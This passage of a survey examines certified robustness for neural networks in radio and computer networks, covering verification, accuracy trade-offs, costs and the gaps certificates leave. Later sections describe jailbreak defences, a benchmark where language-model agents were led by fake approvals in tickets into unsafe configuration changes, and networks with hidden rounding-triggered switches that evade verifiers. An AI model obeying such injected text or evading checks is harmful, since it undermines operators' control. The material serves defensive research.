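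Another approach is to check each of the network's choices instead of verifying the network itself. In *Interference-Calibrated Algebraically Projected Antenna Selection with Certified Graph Learning for Massive MIMO* (2026), a conventional method first chooses 16 of 64 antennas, and a neural network then suggests exchanges. The program uses a formula to estimate the performance of each suggested set and accepts only sets that score at least as well as the conventional choice. Here "certified" means that a set has passed this check.

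A network that makes bad suggestions can then do little harm, because the program rejects them. But the check is only as reliable as the channel estimate and the users' interference reports that its formula uses. An attacker who disturbs the reference signals or sends false reports could make a poor set of antennas look good.

Shen and Li (2025), in *A Method to Verify Neural Network Decoders Against Adversarial Attacks*, study networks that correct transmission errors in received data. Their perturbation set describes an attacker whose power lies within a given range. They use interval analysis to compute a verified upper bound and propose it as a measure of how well a network resists attack. This measure depends on how loose the intervals are as well as how robust the network is, so a network can score badly because it is hard to analyse.

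The image-decoder paper also cites two earlier proofs from work led by Le, one for a network that controls transmit power in a base station with many antennas and one for a network that predicts mobile traffic. Le and colleagues say the earlier wireless proofs each cover one decision or one quantity, with a single source of noise. A decoder with thousands of outputs, subject to both noise and a phase error, is a harder case.

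### Policies for video and congestion control

Researchers have also applied verification to control policies in ordinary computer networks. Dethise, Canini and Narodytska (2021), in *Analyzing Learning-Based Networked Systems with Formal Verification*, examine Pensieve, a policy that sets the quality of the next few seconds of an online video by choosing among six bit rates. It has about 110,000 parameters and 25 inputs, such as recent download speeds and the amount of video already in the buffer.

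They use mixed integer linear programming, a form of optimisation in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each ReLU has a variable that is 1 if the ReLU is active and 0 if it is inactive, and a solver searches for a counterexample.

Other researchers had noticed that Pensieve rarely selected one of the six bit rates. Pensieve outputs a probability for each bit rate, and Dethise and colleagues proved that no possible input gives this one the highest probability. Tests could only have shown that such inputs were rare. A player that draws at random from the probabilities could still pick this bit rate.

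Dethise and colleagues exclude inputs that cannot occur in a working system, such as a buffer that holds more video than its capacity. This speeds up the search and avoids meaningless counterexamples. But an attacker who can write to the stored measurements does not have to respect such limits, so a security proof can rely on them only if another program rejects impossible values.

*Canopy* (2024) describes a way to use interval bounds to train neural networks for congestion control. A congestion controller sets the congestion window, which is the amount of data a sender may have in transit at once. In the controller Orca, for example, a neural network adjusts the window that the standard internet method has calculated. One property to be proved concerns how the window changes after several consecutive measurements of long delays, and another concerns how it changes after several of short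 delays. A proof covers every history of delays within the stated range, including those that never came up in training.

The table compares the perturbation sets for five of these models.

| Model | Property or quantity | Perturbation set | What the set describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image decoder | Mean error of the image | Three standard deviations of noise per axis, one shared rotation | Noise and estimation error |
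| Image classifier with radio link | Label stays the same | Ranges around one generator's noise, blur, channel noise | One trained attacker, plus noise |
| Channel decoder | Upper bound used as a score | Attacks within a power range | Attacker |
| Pensieve | One bit rate never scores highest | All possible inputs | Operating conditions |
| Orca | Change in the congestion window | Delay histories within a range | Operating conditions |

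Sets of operating conditions can be very large, because the property requires sensible behaviour rather than an unchanged output. The earlier rule that a power-saving program must never switch off a busy cell is such a property. A proof of it would protect against an attacker who makes small changes to the measurements, but not against one who makes a busy cell look empty.

The proofs for Pensieve and Orca cover individual decisions. Dethise and colleagues note that verifying a control policy is a larger problem than verifying its neural network, because both the policy's decisions and outside events change the state of the system. A controller could satisfy a property at every step and still make traffic swing between too much and too little.

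In open radio networks, scale is also a problem. According to the survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (2026), researchers have made less progress in verifying the neural networks inside xApps than simplified models of how xApps behave. Exact verification takes a lot of computation when a policy has many input measurements, a continuous range of actions or a large network. The survey therefore places formal verification offline and in the non-real-time controller, before an operator admits an xApp, and leaves monitoring and enforcement to the near-real-time controller.

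## What robustness costs in accuracy, computation and energy

Le and colleagues could certify their image decoder only after training that lowered its image quality. Such losses are common, and researchers disagree about whether they are unavoidable or due to weaknesses in current training methods.

### One reliable measurement and many weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, construct a problem that no model can solve both accurately and robustly. Recast as jamming detection, half the links are clear and half are jammed, and the detector receives two kinds of measurement:

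- One reliable measurement is +1 for a clear link and −1 for a jammed one, except that it has the wrong sign 5% of the time.
- Each of d weak measurements follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1, centred on +η (eta) for a clear link and −η for a jammed one.

With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak measurement has the right sign only 51% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so it has the right sign 99.9% of the time. A model trained for clean accuracy will therefore rely on the average.

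An attacker who can change every number by 2η (0.06 here) can make the weak measurements of a clear link look exactly like those of a jammed one. The average then has the wrong sign 99.9% of the time.

The same attack limits every possible detector. A clear link with altered weak measurements looks just like a genuine jammed link whose reliable measurement happens to be wrong. Inputs with a wrong reliable measurement make up 5% of the total. A detector with 99% clean accuracy can afford errors on only 1% of all inputs, so it must follow the weak measurements in at least four-fifths of those cases. It will then also follow them in at least four-fifths of the attacked cases that look the same, which limits its robust accuracy to 19%. In general, if e is the clean error rate and p is the chance that the reliable measurement is right,

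robust accuracy ≤ e × p/(1 − p)

At 96% clean accuracy, robust accuracy can be at most 76%. A detector that uses only the reliable measurement gets 95% on both, so robustness lowers clean accuracy by about five points in this problem.

More training data would not help, because the limit comes from the problem itself. The limit applies only if the attacker is strong enough to reverse the weak measurements. The theorem proves that such problems exist, but not that recognising photographs or radio interference is one of them. In experiments on images, Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training raised clean accuracy when training examples were scarce and lowered it when they were plentiful.

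### The distance between classes

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, reply that real images are not like this. They measured the l-infinity distance between images with different labels in four collections. In CIFAR-10, the two closest training images with different labels are 0.212 apart on a scale from 0 to 1, about seven times the usual attack budget of 0.031. After they set aside a few duplicates and very noisy images, the smallest distance in every collection was at least three times the usual budget.

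If inputs with different labels are always at least 2r apart, some model has perfect clean accuracy and perfect robust accuracy for any attack budget below r. One such model measures the distance from an input to the nearest possible member of each class and picks the closest class. An unaltered input is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from the others. An attack that moves the input by less than r leaves it less than r from its own class and more than r from the others, so the label stays the same.

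Both theorems are correct, but the second does not apply to the jamming problem, where the classes overlap because bell curves extend indefinitely. The dispute is about which case real data resemble, and distances within a sample are weak evidence on that. In a sample of 60,000 examples from the jamming problem, the closest two with different labels would be about 4.4 apart, more than 70 times the attacker's budget. The sample would easily pass the separation test, even though the trade-off is certain. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements describe the collected images and not the whole source they came from.

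Their model also requires knowledge of every possible member of each class. Copying the label of the nearest training images instead gets only about 35% of CIFAR-10 test images right, according to *Mixing Classifiers to Alleviate the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off* (Bai, Anderson and Sojoudi, 2023).

The training experiments of Yang and colleagues are better evidence that current methods are partly responsible for the loss of accuracy. An adversarially trained network was right on 93.5% of attacked training images but only 43.5% of attacked test images, so much of its robustness did not carry over to new images. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, raised the best attacked accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 48.6% to 52.3% without lowering clean accuracy.

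Other kinds of data are less well separated. *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (2021) examined 13 datasets and found nearly identical examples with different labels in five of them. In the worst case, separating the classes required removing 32% of the examples. Such overlap occurred mostly when the features were yes-or-no values, so network models that work from alarms or coarse counters may face a real trade-off between accuracy and robustness even if image classifiers do not.

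### Results on CIFAR-10

The table compares networks on the same photographs. The first five rows come from RobustBench, whose leading entry dates from 2024. The other rows come from *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026), which presents a network with a small Lipschitz constant.

| Network | Perturbation set | Clean | Attacked | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | l-infinity, 8/255 | 94.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
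| Adversarial training, 2018 | l-infinity, 8/255 | 87.1% | 44.0% | not listed |
| Adversarial training, current leader | l-infinity, 8/255 | 93.7% | 73.7% | not listed |
| Mixture of an accurate and a robust network, 2024 | l-infinity, 8/255 | 95.2% | 69.7% | not listed |
| Certified training, 2020 | l-infinity, 8/255 | 44.7% | 32.6% | 32.2% |
| LipNeXt, 2026 | l2, 36/255 | 92.7% | at least 81.7% | 81.7% |
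| LipNeXt, 2026 | l2, 72/255 | 92.7% | at least 68.6% | 68.6% |
| LipNeXt, 2026 | l2, 108/255 | 92.7% | at least 55.8% | 55.8% |

The LipNeXt figures are not comparable with the leader's 73.7% because the two results measure the size of an attack differently. Changing each of the 3,072 input numbers by 8/255, the l-infinity limit, produces a change with an l2 length of about 443/255, twelve times the smallest LipNeXt radius.

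Between 2018 and 2024, the loss of clean accuracy from adversarial training fell from nearly eight points to about one. The comparison favors the newer network, which is much larger than the ordinary network and was trained on 300 million additional synthetic images, but it still suggests that most of the early loss was avoidable. Robust accuracy is still at least 20 points below clean accuracy, and the gap is wider on harder tasks. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 labels, the top model on RobustBench has 75.2% clean accuracy and 42.7% accuracy under attack.

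### Certified training

Adversarial training reduces the loss at the worst input an attack finds, and that loss is only a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Certified training instead reduces an upper bound on the worst-case loss, usually one computed with intervals. In the small worked network from the section on deterministic certificates, the true minimum margin was 1.5 and the interval bound was −0.5. A common classifier loss, ln(1 + e^(−margin)), is 0.20 at the true minimum and 0.97 at the interval bound.

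Training on the upper bound pushes a network towards weights for which the bound is tight. Almost all of the 2020 network's accuracy under attack in the table is therefore proven, but the network classifies fewer than half of the unaltered photographs correctly.

Training with the more precise linear bounds gives worse results than training with intervals. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, cite earlier work that attributes this to tighter bounds sometimes making the loss jump as the weights change, which makes it harder to minimise.

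The best current methods mix the two losses. With a weight of one quarter on the interval loss, the mixed loss in the example is 0.75 × 0.20 + 0.25 × 0.97 = 0.39. Because the mixed loss is not a bound, a low value does not prove that the network is robust, and a verifier has to certify the finished network. This can require powerful hardware. The experiments in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) used machines with four Nvidia H100 processors each.

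Melis and colleagues change the adversarial part of the mixture by training their network to give an attacked image the same scores that an adversarially trained "teacher" network gives the clean image. They report the highest certified accuracy so far for ReLU networks on several benchmarks.

How much certified training reduces accuracy depends on the task. *CTBENCH* (2024) compares methods under the same setup. On handwritten digits with changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, one certified method had a clean accuracy of 99.18%, against 99.50% for ordinary training, and another reached a certified accuracy of 98.52%. The best adversarially trained network had an accuracy of 98.95% under attack and may well be robust, but its certified accuracy was almost zero because the verifier could not prove that robustness.

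On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255, a certified method had 36.1% accuracy under attack, slightly above the 35.9% from plain PGD training but well below the accuracy of the best adversarial methods. Networks with small Lipschitz constants have the highest certified accuracy at this budget, according to *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026).

### Larger networks and generated images

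LipNeXt uses orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input without changing its length. Between these rotations and reflections, it moves some features to neighbouring positions in the image, which also preserves length. The product of its layers' norms is therefore 1, which is close to its true Lipschitz constant.

Earlier networks of this kind gained little from growing beyond a few tens of millions of parameters, partly because keeping their matrices orthogonal took so much computation. LipNeXt updates each matrix by multiplying it by a small rotation, which takes little computation to approximate, and corrects the accumulated error once per pass through the training data. Hu and colleagues trained versions with up to 2 billion parameters.

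Larger networks were not always more robust. On CIFAR-10, enlarging a network from 64 million to 256 million parameters raised clean accuracy from 81.5% to 85.0% but lowered certified accuracy at a radius of 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%, because the larger network overfitted the 50,000 training images. Adding images from a generative model raised the larger network's clean accuracy to 88.2% and its certified accuracy to 54.9%. The version in the table has 512 million parameters and was also trained on generated images.

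On ImageNet, the 2-billion-parameter network was much less accurate when trained to guarantee robustness over a larger radius. It had 57.0% clean and 41.2% certified accuracy when trained for a radius of 36/255, but 41.0% and 22.4% when trained for a radius of 1. At that radius, the smoothed network that Cohen and colleagues published in 2019 had 57% clean and 37% certified accuracy, but certifying each photograph took about 100,000 runs of the network.

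### Mixing an accurate and a robust model

A designer can also combine a robust model with an accurate one by taking a weighted average of the probabilities they assign to each label. Bai and colleagues give the robust model a weight of α and the accurate model a weight of 1 − α. They prove that the mixture predicts the robust model's label throughout a region if α is at least ½ and, everywhere in that region, the robust model's probability for that label exceeds its probability for any other label by at least (1 − α)/α.

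Suppose the robust model's weight α is 0.6, so the required lead is 0.67. If the robust model gives "clear" a probability of at least 0.85 and "jammed" at most 0.15 everywhere in the region, its lead is at least 0.70. Even if an attacker makes the accurate model give "jammed" a probability of 1, the combined score is at least 0.6 × 0.85 = 0.51 for "clear" and at most 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.49 for "jammed". When the robust model's lead is below 0.67, the accurate model can change the result, which raises clean accuracy but gives up the guarantee for those inputs.

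The mixture in the table combines an ordinary network with a robust one. On RobustBench, a robust network of the same design by itself has 93.3% accuracy on clean inputs and 70.7% under attack, so mixing gained about two points of clean accuracy and lost about one under attack. The operator has to run both networks on every input.

### Forecasting traffic in Milan

An earlier experiment measured the trade-off on mobile-network data. Ilbert, Hoang and colleagues (2023), in *Breaking Boundaries*, predicted hourly call volumes at 100 base stations in Milan from the volumes one, two and 24 hours before. They compared an ordinary forecaster, an adversarially trained one and a hybrid. The hybrid runs a detector, passes suspicious data through a second network that tries to remove the perturbation, and then uses the ordinary forecaster. The table gives the mean squared error, with volumes scaled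 from 0 to 1. In the attacked case, PGD could change each of the three past values by up to 0.3.

| Forecaster | Clean data | All data attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0173 | 0.1145 |
| Adversarially trained | 0.0509 | 0.0579 |
| Hybrid | 0.0188 | 0.0760 |

Adversarial training nearly tripled the forecaster's error on clean data. This is an extreme case, because the forecaster trained only on attacked data and with a very large attack budget. Call volumes had an average standard deviation of 0.26, so always predicting a station's mean would give an error of about 0.068, which no attacker could increase. The adversarially trained forecaster is only slightly better than this baseline, and the hybrid is worse when all its data are under attack.

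Ilbert and colleagues argue that the hybrid could avoid the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. It did well on clean data even though its detector raised false alarms on 39% of clean sequences. But they computed every attack against the ordinary forecaster. An adaptive attacker would also try to evade the detector, so the hybrid's worst-case error may be higher than they measured.

### Time per decision

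An xApp has between 10 milliseconds and 1 second to act. Suppose one pass through its model takes 0.1 milliseconds. Smoothing with 10,000 noisy copies of the input, run one after another, would take the full second and leave no time to collect measurements or send commands. A Lipschitz certificate needs about one pass.

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, propose a compromise that uses a quick test on a single noisy copy of the input to decide whether to approve a prediction. They set the test's threshold using a held-out sample of inputs. The table applies the assumed 0.1 milliseconds per pass to their pass counts and to the usual numbers of smoothing samples.

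| Method | Passes per input | Time in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz certificate | 1 | 0.1 ms |
| Quick test, with 50 passes to choose the label | 51 | 5.1 ms |
| Quick test, with smoothing when it rejects | 829 on average | 83 ms |
| Smoothing, 2,000 copies | 2,000 | 200 ms |
| Smoothing, 10,000 copies | 10,000 | 1 s |
| Smoothing, 100,000 copies | 100,000 | 10 s |

Parallel hardware shortens these times. A processor that handles 100 copies at once could finish 10,000 in 10 milliseconds, provided each batch takes no longer than a single pass. Small computers at a base station have less capacity for parallel processing. Lin and colleagues ran their faster method on two such machines, a Jetson Orin Nano and a Raspberry Pi 4, but the radii it produces are estimates, not certificates.

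Methods that need less computation certify fewer predictions or give weaker guarantees. On ImageNet at an l2 radius of 0.14 (almost exactly 36/255), Zargarbashi and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 56.1% for smoothing with 2,000 copies, while LipNeXt reaches 41.2% in a single pass. The share of predictions that pass the quick test, whether or not they are correct, is 56.1%, compared with 70.1% for smoothing.

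Its guarantee is also only an average. In the setting studied, at most 5% of future inputs may receive approval after an attack has changed the label. This limit holds even though the attacker sees each clean input before choosing the perturbation, but the failures could all fall on one class of input, such as the busiest cells.

### Energy

Parallel hardware saves time, but it still has to run every pass. If smoothing keeps a 100-watt processor busy continuously, the processor uses 2.4 kilowatt-hours a day for one model. Computing one Lipschitz certificate a second would use 0.24 watt-hours a day, not counting idle power.

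In *The energetic cost of mitigating AI attacks in cellular networks*, Losada, Luo-Chen and colleagues (2026) directly measured the energy use of a defence against poisoned training data rather than altered inputs. The defender splits the training data into parts, trains a separate model on each and takes a majority vote, so a few false examples can corrupt only a few votes. The experiment used desktop computers and CIFAR-10 photographs, not a cellular network.

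When Losada and colleagues split the training data into parts and trained a model on each, accuracy stayed around 80% with 15 parts but fell to about 50% with 500, because each model had so little training data. Using 500 parts also took over 200 watt-hours more energy, an increase of more than 10%. The share of poisoned data made no clear difference to energy use. The study compares two strengths of the same defence, so its figures do not show how much more energy a defended model uses than an undefended one.

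Each version of a model needs training only once, but voting happens at every decision. At 0.1 milliseconds per pass, 15 models add little delay, but 500 passes would take 50 milliseconds, too long for the fastest xApps. A 100-watt processor running smoothing continuously would use the extra 200 watt-hours in two hours.

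## What a certificate leaves unprotected

A certificate is a proof about one model and one perturbation set. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, warn that such proofs can become "security theater" if people mistake them for protection of the whole system. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, had defended certificates against similar doubts. (The ℓp norms include l2 and l-infinity.) The two papers largely agree on the mathematics but differ on how much protection it gives in practice, which depends on whether anything keeps attackers within the assumed limits.

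### Stable answers and right answers

A certificate shows that a model's answer stays the same near an input, but not that the answer is right. Cullen and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that ignores its input and returns the same label 75% of the time. Smoothing takes a majority vote of its outputs, so the final answer never changes. At a noise level of 0.5, the usual formula gives every input a valid certificate with a radius of about 0.34.

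One reply is that certified accuracy counts only test inputs that are both certified and correctly labeled by the model, so a useless classifier should score badly. Mangal and colleagues prove that certified accuracy, measured over the whole data distribution, is a lower bound on accuracy under any attack within the budget. They assume that inputs with different true labels lie at least 2ε apart, so that a permitted change never alters the right answer.

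A useless classifier can score well on an unbalanced test set. If 5% of links are jammed, a detector that always returns "clear" has a clean, robust and certified accuracy of 95% at any radius, yet it never detects a jammed link. Reporting accuracy separately for each label would reveal the problem, because the detector would score 100% on clear links and 0% on jammed ones.

Certified accuracy is also an average over past labeled examples. For a new input, the operator can compute the certified radius but does not know the true label, so the operator cannot tell from the certificate whether the input is among the 5% that the detector gets wrong.

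### Certificates for altered inputs

Cullen and colleagues also point out that a certifier can certify an input that an attacker has already altered. In the toy jamming example, the classifier returns "clear" when signal quality exceeds the error rate. Suppose a jammed link produces the input (0.2, 0.7), and a malicious app with write access to the shared data replaces it with (1, 0). The classifier then returns "clear" with a certified radius of 0.71, the distance to the nearest point where the two numbers are equal. No valid input has a larger certified radius.

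Mangal and colleagues reply that an input certified for the attacker's whole budget, as in GloRo's run-time check, still has the same label as the original. A certified radius of 0.71 therefore means that either the answer is the same as it would have been without an attack, or someone changed the input by more than 0.71. In the example, the app changed it by 1.06.

Cullen and colleagues accept this for attackers who stay within the limit, so it matters what enforces that limit. Transmit power and distance limit a hostile transmitter. An app that can overwrite stored measurements has no such limit unless another program compares the stored measurements with the originals, and that program would detect the attack without a certificate.

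Altered inputs may tend to have small certified radii, because many attacks stop just past the decision boundary. Cullen and colleagues treat a small radius as a rough warning sign at best, since no theorem links small radii to attacks. An attacker who can choose any input will choose one far from the boundary, as happened with the malicious app.

They also argue that certificates can help attackers, who can skip the certified region and search outside it, and therefore recommend showing certificates only to those with trusted access to the model. The guarantee inside the region still holds against an attacker who has seen the certificate, but failures outside the region may become easier to find.

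### A change of norm

A certificate in one norm can cover much less in another. An attacker who changes each of d numbers by t makes a change with an l2 length of t√d. This stays within a certified radius r only if

t ≤ r/√d

A radio signal of 128 samples, with two numbers per sample, has d = 256. An l2 radius of 1 then covers an l-infinity change of only 1/16, or 0.0625 per number. It also covers a change of 1 to a single number, 0.5 to each of four numbers, or 0.25 to each of sixteen.

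Converting an l-infinity certificate to an l2 certificate also loses coverage. A certificate of 0.0625 in l-infinity covers every l2 change only up to a length of 0.0625, although the corners of its region are at an l2 distance of 1 from the input. Cullen and colleagues give the general rule for any two norms.

The model may still be robust outside the covered region, but the certificate does not establish it. For some models, no larger guarantee is possible. The linear classifier with 1,024 inputs had an l2 safe distance of 5ε, which converts to a change of 5ε/32 in each input. The l-infinity attack begins to work at exactly that size.

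Mangal and colleagues regard resistance to small norm-bounded changes as a minimum requirement for safe use, not a complete defence. They note that the same methods can cover other changes, such as rotation by a limited angle. Le and colleagues did this for the phase error in their image decoder. Separate certificates for noise and rotation do not cover an input that has both, so the perturbation set must include combinations of noise and rotation.

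Ideally, a certificate would cover every change that preserves an input's meaning, but Mangal and colleagues doubt that anyone can formally define the set of such changes. Using a second model to judge whether two inputs mean the same thing does not help, because an attacker can try to fool both models at once.

### When the traffic changes

Inputs can fall outside the perturbation set even without an attacker, as about three-quarters of transmissions did for the image decoder. The ordinary inputs for which a team computes certificates can also change. Suppose a detector had a certified accuracy of 55% on last year's traffic, and a new service now supplies 20% of the inputs. If the other 80% are like last year's, the detector's certified accuracy is now between 44% and 64%. The team would need labelled examples from the new service to narrow that range.

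Without labels, the operator can still track the share of live inputs that receive a certificate. A sudden fall can warn of a problem, but a steady share doesn't show that predictions are still accurate, because a classifier that always gives the same answer would receive a certificate on every input. Each certificate also applies only to a particular set of weights, so the operator needs new certificates whenever the model is retrained.

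### Certificates for text

Operators' intents, logs and trouble tickets reach language models as text, which has no useful l2 ball. A common measure for text is edit distance, the smallest number of character insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one text into another. Interval bounds work poorly with edit distance because they require inputs of fixed length, and if an attacker may replace any character, the box around the text contains every other text of that length.

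*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) computes a Lipschitz constant for edit distance instead. Because the inner layers of a network produce lists of vectors, not characters, the paper uses a related distance that also allows for inserted and deleted vectors. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a limit on how much one edit can change the margin. For example, if the margin is 2.7 and the constant is 1, two edits cannot change the classifier's label.

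Convolutional networks that sort news articles have a reported certified accuracy of 38.80% against one edit and 13.93% against two. Each certificate takes a single run of the network. *CERT-ED* (2024) also certifies text classifiers for edit distance, but it uses smoothing, and its certificates have a stated probability of error.

These limits are far too small for the attacks that network operators fear. Inserting the sentence "Approved by the duty manager." into a ticket takes 29 edits. A single edit can also change the right answer. For example, adding a zero to "limit this user to 10 Mbit/s" should change the network's settings. The assumption that inputs with different right answers lie far apart therefore fails for such text, and a model that never reacted to one edit would get at least one of the two requests wrong.

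### Certificates against jailbreaks

Jailbreaks are prompts that make a language model give answers its developers trained it to refuse. The SmoothLLM defence makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, and takes a majority vote on whether the responses are harmful. Its original certificate assumes that an attack always fails once at least k characters of the attacker's text have changed.

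Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this assumption on two models with 7 billion parameters and found that attacks became gradually less successful with more changes, instead of failing completely after a certain number. On Llama 2, one fitted curve gives a success rate of about 4% after six changes and never falls below 1.3%. They therefore assume only that an attack fails with a stated probability, such as 95%, after k changes. For a 240-character prompt, they calculate that ten copies are typically enough to block an attack at least 95% of the time.

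This figure depends on which attacks were measured, and a new attack might survive more changes. The measured rates are also averages over many attack texts. If one text in 20 survives nearly every change, it will win nearly every vote, however many copies the defence makes. The result is an estimate based on known attacks, much like attacked accuracy, and not a bound on all attacks.

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) contains an error in its proof. The method hides a random part of each copy of the prompt. The paper reports an average certified radius of 14.6 edits when copies keep 70% of the tokens (words or parts of words). But an altered token then appears in 70% of the copies, and a certificate has to allow for the model failing on every one of those copies, so it cannot cover even one edit.

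The mistake is in the last step. If s is the share of copies without an altered token, the proof shows that the winning label needs a lead of more than 2(1 − s), but the theorem requires only 1 − 2s. For one edit, s is 0.3, so the theorem requires a lead of 0.4 when the lead would have to be more than 1.4, which is impossible because a lead cannot exceed 1.

Small language models may also be used as encoders to compress messages before transmission. According to *Closing the Semantic-Edge Gap* (2026), no certification framework exists for this use, because compression and a radio channel lie between the input and the decision. Le and colleagues verified an encoder, channel, decoder and classifier together, but only for images.

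### A check outside the language model

*Agents Should Replace Narrow Predictive AI as the Orchestrator in 6G AI-RAN* (2026) supports letting language models run radio networks, but argues that they will be too vulnerable without provable limits on what they can do. Such limits need not come from a proof about the model. In *NetInjectBench*, Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues (2026) tested three small language models that read tickets, logs and chat messages and then chose an action. In 80 of the 130 scenarios, the text contained malicious instructions, such as a fake approval or emergency. The table shows how often these attacks led to an unsafe action.

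| Defence | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|
| None | 82.5% |
| Safety instructions in the prompt | 25.6% |
| Repeated reminders | 21.7% |
| Marking the untrusted text | 18.3% |
| Second model call that judges the action | 10.0% |
| Ban on all configuration changes | 5.0% |
| Check against trusted change records | 0% |

The ban also blocked every legitimate change, while the check allowed them all because it compares each proposed change with a separate record of the approved device, change and maintenance window.

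There were no unsafe actions in 240 trials, so the true rate for such attacks is probably below 1.6%. For configuration changes, the design of the check is better evidence of safety than this count, because the check ignores the untrusted text. No wording can get an unapproved change through while the records and the checking program remain intact. This worst-case guarantee covers all possible texts and holds for any language model.

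The certificate does not prevent an agent from making a wrong diagnosis or failing to make a necessary change. The tests also stopped after one action, so they did not cover malicious text that an agent retrieves in one step and acts on in the next.

### Faults in certifiers

A correct theorem gives no protection if the program that applies it has a bug. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found three faults in the published program for GloRo, the design that certifies inputs with a global Lipschitz constant:

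- The program could compute far too small a constant for a layer with small weights. An attacker who supplies the model can halve the weights of one layer and double those of the next, again and again, without changing the model's outputs.
- It certified any input for which all labels had equal scores, at any radius. The margin is then zero, so the correct radius is also zero.
- Rounding could reduce the constant to zero for extremely small weights.

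Tobler and colleagues exploited the first fault by altering a handwritten-digit classifier that had no robustness training. The program reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at an l2 radius of 1.58, but an attack within that radius succeeded on 8,682 of the certified test images. An attacker who knows the model can exploit the second fault by searching for an input that makes every score zero. The researchers confirmed that this works on three image models.

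They then wrote a new certifier in Dafny, a programming language whose tools check a proof that the code meets its specification. The certifier calculates with exact fractions, and its estimate of each layer's norm approaches the true value from above, so stopping early cannot make the constant too small.

More complex verifiers are harder to check in this way. *SoundnessBench* (2024), a set of test problems with hidden counterexamples, revealed bugs in three established verifiers, including α,β-CROWN.

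### Rounding in the deployed model

Most proofs treat a network's numbers as exact, but computers round them. In single precision, a common number format, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ equals 0 because the first addition rounds away the 1. In double precision the answer is 1. The order of the additions can also change the result, and that order can vary between machines or between runs on the same machine.

Attackers can exploit this without tampering with the model. In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) searched for failures just inside the certified radius. They found failures for up to 15% of a neural network's inputs when they measured the attack's length with ordinary software, and for fewer when they used a strict upper bound on its length.

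In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks with a hidden switch triggered by rounding differences. The networks behave normally in exact arithmetic but can change their behaviour on a machine with a particular precision or order of operations. These networks misled every verifier tested. A malicious xApp developer could use this method to pass an operator's verification and still cause harm on the controller.

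Tobler and colleagues' new certifier is also vulnerable, because its proof assumes that the network itself runs in exact arithmetic. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, looked for false certificates in three ordinary image models and found them only at radii of about two millionths or less. A search at the usual radii found none.

Murray then tampered with the models by adding a million or more to every value in the last hidden layer and cancelling the effect in the next layer. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, but it makes rounding errors about a million times larger. The digit network was still 98.33% accurate, and the certifier approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images at a radius of 0.3. For 24 of those, the network gave a different label to an image within that radius. In the tampered CIFAR-10 network, 7.9% of the certificates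 were false.

Murray solves this by calculating a limit on the rounding error over the whole region and requiring a margin large enough to cover it. This still takes only milliseconds per input. A proof checker has confirmed the theory, but not the program that applies it. Rounding is a minor concern for models from a trusted source, but an operator who certifies one from an unknown source needs a check of this kind.

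### From one decision to a feedback loop

Even a sound certificate for the deployed model covers only one decision, and each decision in a network affects later measurements. Suppose a policy chooses among a few fixed actions, and an attacker can change each input by at most ε. If the first input the policy receives has a certified radius of at least ε, the policy takes the same action as it would without the attack. Apart from chance events, the network then moves to the same next state. The same reasoning applies to each later decision, so the attack has no effect as long as every decision has such a certificate.

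A single uncertified decision ends the guarantee for the whole sequence, because the network may then move to a state it would not otherwise have reached. Later certificates still hold, but only for decisions in that new state. If 99% of decisions are certified and the uncertified ones occur independently, the chance that 100 consecutive decisions are all certified is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

If the output is a quantity, such as transmit power, a certificate usually limits how much an attack can change it instead of ruling out any change. Suppose an attack can add an error of up to 0.1 at each step. If the network shrinks earlier errors by a fifth each time, the total never exceeds 0.5. If it enlarges them by a fifth, the total can reach 2.6 after ten steps. The certificate is the same in both cases, so the engineer also needs to know whether the network shrinks or enlarges earlier errors,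 and by how much.

### Several models and fallback rules

When one model's output is another's input, the second model's certificate must cover every shift that the first model's certificate allows. For example, a load forecast might be certified to shift by at most 5 percentage points under attack, while the switching program that uses it is certified only for shifts of up to 3. Both certificates are correct, but together they do not guarantee that a busy cell stays on.

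Certified programs can still conflict when they run side by side. One xApp may raise a cell's power to reach distant users while another lowers it to reduce interference. Proving that this conflict cannot happen requires a property that covers both programs.

Gaps in coverage also add up. If three models each have certificates for 90% of situations, all three are certified at once in 70% to 90% of situations.

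Mangal and colleagues cite evidence that robust models still help whole systems. In studies of vehicles and other machines that rely on cameras, more accurate vision models allowed stronger safety proofs. Models trained for robustness also tended to be more accurate on inputs where they were robust. This link between robustness and accuracy is a correlation, but it gives an operator some reason to trust certified answers more than uncertified ones.

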